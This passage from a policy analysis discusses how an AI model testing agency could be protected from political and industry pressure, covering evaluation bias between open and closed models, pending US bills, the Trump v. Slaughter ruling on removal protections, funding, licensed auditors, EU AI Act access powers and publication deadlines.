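Developers continued to submit face recognition algorithms to NIST after its 2019 study. They had more to gain from testing than frontier AI developers do, since government agencies and other buyers consult NIST's rankings, and a small company with a good algorithm can win contracts that way. Frontier AI developers are few and already famous, and most of their customers do not wait for a government's test results. Face recognition developers also had less to lose, because most of their rivals had the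 same fault and appeared in the same report. NIST held a working copy of each algorithm, so a developer could not cut off access halfway through testing.

### Open-weight models and who gets criticised

Testers of open-weight models escape most of these problems. They can remove the safeguards, run the model for as long as they can pay for the computing, and publish without asking anyone. Their tests are also becoming a better guide to the frontier, because open-weight models are trailing it by less. According to the AI Security Institute, the gap on cyber tasks is four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

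This freedom can make open models look worse than closed ones even when they are not. Suppose testers examine ten open models and ten closed ones, and find serious faults in three of each. If they publish their findings on all three faulty open models but on only one of the faulty closed ones, a reader would conclude that open models were three times as likely to have serious faults, even though every report was accurate.

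American policy probably strengthens this effect. The White House's voluntary pre-release review was to cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore get confidential reviews, while the developers of open models, many of them Chinese, face published evaluations such as CAISI's reports on DeepSeek.

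Some of the extra criticism may be deserved. A developer can repair or withdraw a closed model after a bad result, but it cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. On 26 October 2026, UK AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. The omission was an effective safeguard, but further training by someone else might undo it.

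The bias is also weaker in Britain than in the United States, because UK AISI has published unwelcome findings about closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. To judge how strong it is in either country, readers would need to know how many closed models each institute has tested and how many of those tests found a serious fault. NIST has published how many evaluations it has done, but not how many found a serious fault.

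## Which protections could an AI testing agency be given, and what would each cost?

The law could protect an AI testing agency at every point where outsiders can influence it, but some protections conflict. In the United States, Congress could probably give an agency either a director whom the president can't dismiss at will or the power to demand models from developers, but not both. A duty to publish every result could stop developers from volunteering their models. Most of these protections need legislation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent American testing authority.

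### The proposals in December 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has advanced furthest of the US bills. It would give the US centre a basis in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 in June.

A much larger measure, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has stalled as a discussion draft. Transformer reported that the draft would have overridden more state AI laws than most Democrats could accept. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, then began promoting parts of it separately. One part became the FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reports described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

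| Measure | Main protection | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | A legal basis for the US centre | Approved by a House committee; not law |
| Great American AI Act | More money, and private auditors licensed by the centre | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits of large developers | Introduced on 23 July; not law |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | A federal body that assigns auditors | Published proposal |
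| EU AI Act | A legal power to demand access | In force, with fines possible since August |
| British legislation | Binding rules on the largest developers | Promised in 2024; no government bill |

American bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends, will lapse.

### Leadership after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of a century, the usual American protection for an agency head was a for-cause rule, which let the president dismiss an official only for reasons listed in law, such as neglect or misconduct. Members of the Federal Trade Commission had this protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, telling her only that keeping her was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

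On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the for-cause rule itself in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The commission exercises it by making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld such protection in 1935.

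An AI testing agency that only measures models and reports the results does none of those three things. The Court expressly did not rule on bodies without executive power, and it cited an older case that treated powers of "an investigative and informative nature" as a possible aid to Congress. To qualify for protection on this basis, a testing agency would probably have to leave the Commerce Department. It could resemble the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government on Congress's behalf. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early.

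Moving the tester to Congress would replace the president's political control with that of Congress. The Court warned that agencies insulated from the president often become more subservient to Congress. That warning applies to testers too, since Congress cut the Bureau of Standards' industrial research in 1933 and the back-pain agency's budget in the 1990s.

The opening would also narrow if the agency gained power over developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's view that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Ordering a developer to hand over a model would very likely count. Congress could try to avoid this by having a regulator demand the model and a protected laboratory test it, but the president could then cut off the laboratory's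 supply of models by replacing the regulator's head.

A smaller protection, a limit on dismissing the centre's director, might still be lawful inside the Commerce Department. Under the House bill, the commerce secretary, not the president, would appoint the director. This may make the director an "inferior officer", meaning one who works under a superior official. Earlier decisions let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers with limited duties, but the Court did not say in *Slaughter* whether Congress still can. The bill gives the director neither a fixed term nor any protection from dismissal.

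Fixed terms remain lawful if the president can cut them short, but then they do little more than make a dismissal conspicuous. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, during her four-year term. Requiring the Senate to confirm a successor is more useful because it makes installing a loyalist harder, but it can also leave the post empty for a long time.

For agencies run by boards, the Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a minimum number of members for any decision and more than a simple majority to approve it. Both rules could backfire for a testing agency, because a president could dismiss enough members to stop the board from publishing anything. It would be safer to publish reports automatically and require a large majority to withhold one.

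One reason to hesitate before protecting a director at all is that the protection would also cover a bad one. Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreeing with the majority in *Slaughter*, recalled that William Humphrey, who won the 1935 case, was a party loyalist with close connections to lumber companies that had suffered from the commission's publicity. The rule was meant to keep critics of industry in office, but it had protected someone friendly to industry. A good appointment process and a ban on conflicts of interest would reduce this risk but not remove it.

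Britain has no comparable constitutional obstacle. Parliament could take UK AISI out of its ministry by an ordinary law, as it did for official statistics in 2007 when it created the UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament. A later Parliament could reverse the change.

### Money for more than a year

The House bill authorises $20 million a year for the US centre from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, but an authorisation only permits spending. Congress would still have to approve the money separately and could approve less. The same applies to the $100 million a year in the Great American draft, which, according to FedScoop, would cover fiscal 2027 to 2029. The House bill would also expire five years after it became law, so a company that disliked the centre's findings would only need to block the law's renewal.

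Congress could instead appropriate several years' money at once, or give the agency an income outside the yearly budget. Critics usually object that officials would then spend public money with too little scrutiny. Experience also suggests that secure money helps only if the agency's head wants to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024, but in February 2025 the bureau's acting head declined to request its next payment.

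Fees from developers could pay for much more testing than either government now funds, but a developer that pays its own tester could influence the findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, pay them from the fund and assign them to developers. The Gujarat experiment with factory auditors is good evidence for combining a common fund with assigned auditors.

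If five developers each pay $10 million a year into the fund and one leaves because it dislikes a report, the fund loses a fifth of its income. An auditor that two developers hired directly for equal fees would lose half its income if one of them left.

A fifth is still a lot, and the federation's fee would be optional. A developer could threaten to leave, and the threat would be serious because there are so few frontier developers. A compulsory levy would solve this, but it would be harder to get through Congress. The clearinghouse is also vulnerable. The federation proposal cites *Slaughter* as one reason not to rely on federal agencies alone, yet the president could presumably dismiss the head of a federal clearinghouse too. Assigning auditors at random would limit how much that person could interfere.

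### Licensed private auditors

The Great American draft is less cautious about private auditing. It would require developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The US centre would issue the licences. The auditor would check whether the developer was following the law's transparency rules and taking adequate precautions, but the developer would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

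This would add testers that no president could dismiss. But the developer would hire its own examiner, which is what went wrong in Gujarat. The standard is also far vaguer than a limit on soot. Under the draft, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, arising in certain ways such as a cyberattack. An auditor who wanted to keep a client could nearly always conclude that the benefits were large enough.

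Licensing could correct some of this if the centre checked a sample of audits and withdrew licences for bad work. But the power to put an auditor out of business goes beyond measurement, so the centre would have a weaker claim to the exception that *Slaughter* left open. Auditors would also become a new group of companies with reasons to complain about the centre.

### Who decides which models to test?

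Trump's June 2026 order left the NSA to choose models under a classified standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same agency sets and applies the standard, and that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake.

The House bill offers a partial remedy. It would require the US centre to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the systems it covers, and to evaluate frontier systems from developers in the US and in adversary countries. Developers and critics could then see whether the centre was skipping a model that met the definition. That would matter because the centre's main public evaluations have been of Chinese models.

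A fixed list of duties can go out of date quickly in AI, and an elected government has a good claim to set priorities. The bill lets the director keep the list current by updating the definition and adding any other relevant system. A law could also give ministers a say in priorities by letting them add subjects but not remove them. The drawback is that the list of tests would grow with no more money to carry them out.

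### A legal duty to give access

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main example of compulsory access. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand technical documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to show whether the provider has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a "systemic" risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Commission may ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

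Under the EU AI Act, a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The duties on providers began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

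The power has two gaps. Developers don't need the Office's approval before releasing a model, so the Office may evaluate a model only after it has caused harm. The Act also covers only models on the European market, so it probably would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. A legal duty works best for a government whose market developers need.

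The AI Office is more independent of developers and national governments than of the European Commission's own politicians. It does not need developers' goodwill, and EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. But the Office is part of the Commission, whose politicians also promote European AI companies and negotiate trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. They could decide not to open an investigation, and outsiders might never know that the Office's staff had wanted one. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Office to a risk, which makes inaction easier to see, but the panel cannot force the Office to act.

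In Britain, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government had not introduced a bill to do this by early December 2026, although its AI minister had declined in August to rule out a law on testing.

A tester with the power to compel access could lose the cooperation that UK AISI gets from willing developers, because a legal order can obtain a model more easily than an engineer's frank opinion of it. The AI Act lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" before it makes a formal demand, which could preserve some of that cooperation. This approach seems sensible, because a tester could work by agreement and use its legal power only when a developer refused or delayed.

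The House bill goes to the other extreme to encourage candour, keeping access voluntary and barring federal, state and local governments from using information from a developer to regulate the related activity. A developer that knew about a dangerous fault could therefore tell the centre first, then argue that regulators could not use what it had disclosed.

Developers also face pressure to grant voluntary access. The Brennan Center notes that American developers know they may suffer if they release a model against the government's wishes, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models gave them another reason to think so. A law with defined powers and a right of appeal might be fairer to developers than such pressure.

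### A deadline for publication

Under the House bill, the US centre's director "may" publish an evaluation as the director thinks appropriate. This leaves the decision to the director, but the secretary could dismiss a director who published too much. The bill also bars anyone from making a developer's information public without the developer's consent, and does not specify how this applies to test results. The centre could argue that it had produced the result itself, while the developer could answer that the report revealed confidential details of its model. If the developer won, it would have much the same veto over publication as the Ethyl Corporation had in the 1920s.

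A duty to publish by a fixed date would protect results better than leaving publication to discretion. Official statistics already work this way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces its release dates months ahead, and it published the next jobs report on schedule five weeks after President Trump dismissed its commissioner, even though the figures were weak. A delay would have been conspicuous. An AI testing agency has no regular calendar, but a law could count the deadline from the day a developer releases a model.

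Some findings would be dangerous to publish, such as a working method for making a model help with a biological weapon. Computer security researchers face a similar problem. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and waits a further 30 days if the maker repairs it in time. The comparison is imperfect because an AI developer may have no reliable way to remove a dangerous ability from a model.

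A testing law would therefore need an exception for security, and somebody other than the agency's political superiors should decide when it applies. A small panel of scientists with security clearances could review each request to withhold a passage. The agency would still publish the rest of the report, or at least an entry giving the model's name, the version tested and a note that it had withheld something. An attacker would learn little from these entries, and outsiders could tell a withheld report from a test that never happened.

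The main drawback of mandatory publication is that a developer expecting a bad report can refuse a voluntary test, leaving the agency without access. This risk is much smaller where the law also requires developers to give the agency access.

American agencies already have scientific integrity policies, which generally forbid officials to suppress or alter findings for political reasons. These policies are a weak protection because a president can rewrite them by order. In May 2025 Trump's order on "gold standard science" cancelled the changes made under President Biden and put a senior appointee in each agency in charge of alleged violations, so a scientist silenced by one political appointee might have to complain to another. Congress could put the rules into law and have an outside investigator handle complaints, but this would lead to some unfounded complaints and slower reports.

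### A second tester

An agency can also be wrong even when no one has pressured it, and an independent check protects both the public and the company. An outside committee examined the Bureau of Standards' battery tests in 1953, after the dispute over them. An AI agency could arrange such a check in advance.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models and the standards for judging them. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. Government agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres rely heavily on Defense Department funding, which makes them more independent of industry than of the government.

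The benefit of a second tester depends on how differently the two testers work. If each misses a serious fault 30 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 9 percent of the time. If they use the same tests on the same limited version of the model, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second test may add almost nothing. Each extra tester also takes time, which matters under the June order's 30-day limit, and adds another place from which the model could be stolen.

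### Control and distance

The majority in *Slaughter* restated the argument for political control, which is that voters know whom to blame when officials answer to a president. That argument is weaker for measurements than for decisions, so a law could protect an agency's measurements and their publication while leaving ministers to decide how to respond. Ministers who ignored a published warning would lose public support, but that is also a form of democratic control.

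An agency protected from interference may also have little influence on policy. The US centre's tests, for example, had little apparent effect on the June export controls. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because Commerce's task of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A security department might take the findings more seriously, but it would probably publish fewer of them.

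The House bill tries to give the centre influence while keeping it inside NIST. The director would take part in any interagency White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access would be a real gain for a small office, but it would get the findings only to officials, not the public.

Congress could add a duty to reply to the testing agency's recommendations. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and cannot regulate anyone, but the law gives the transport secretary 90 days to answer the board's recommendations in writing, with reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would let the commerce secretary reject the testers' advice but require written reasons.
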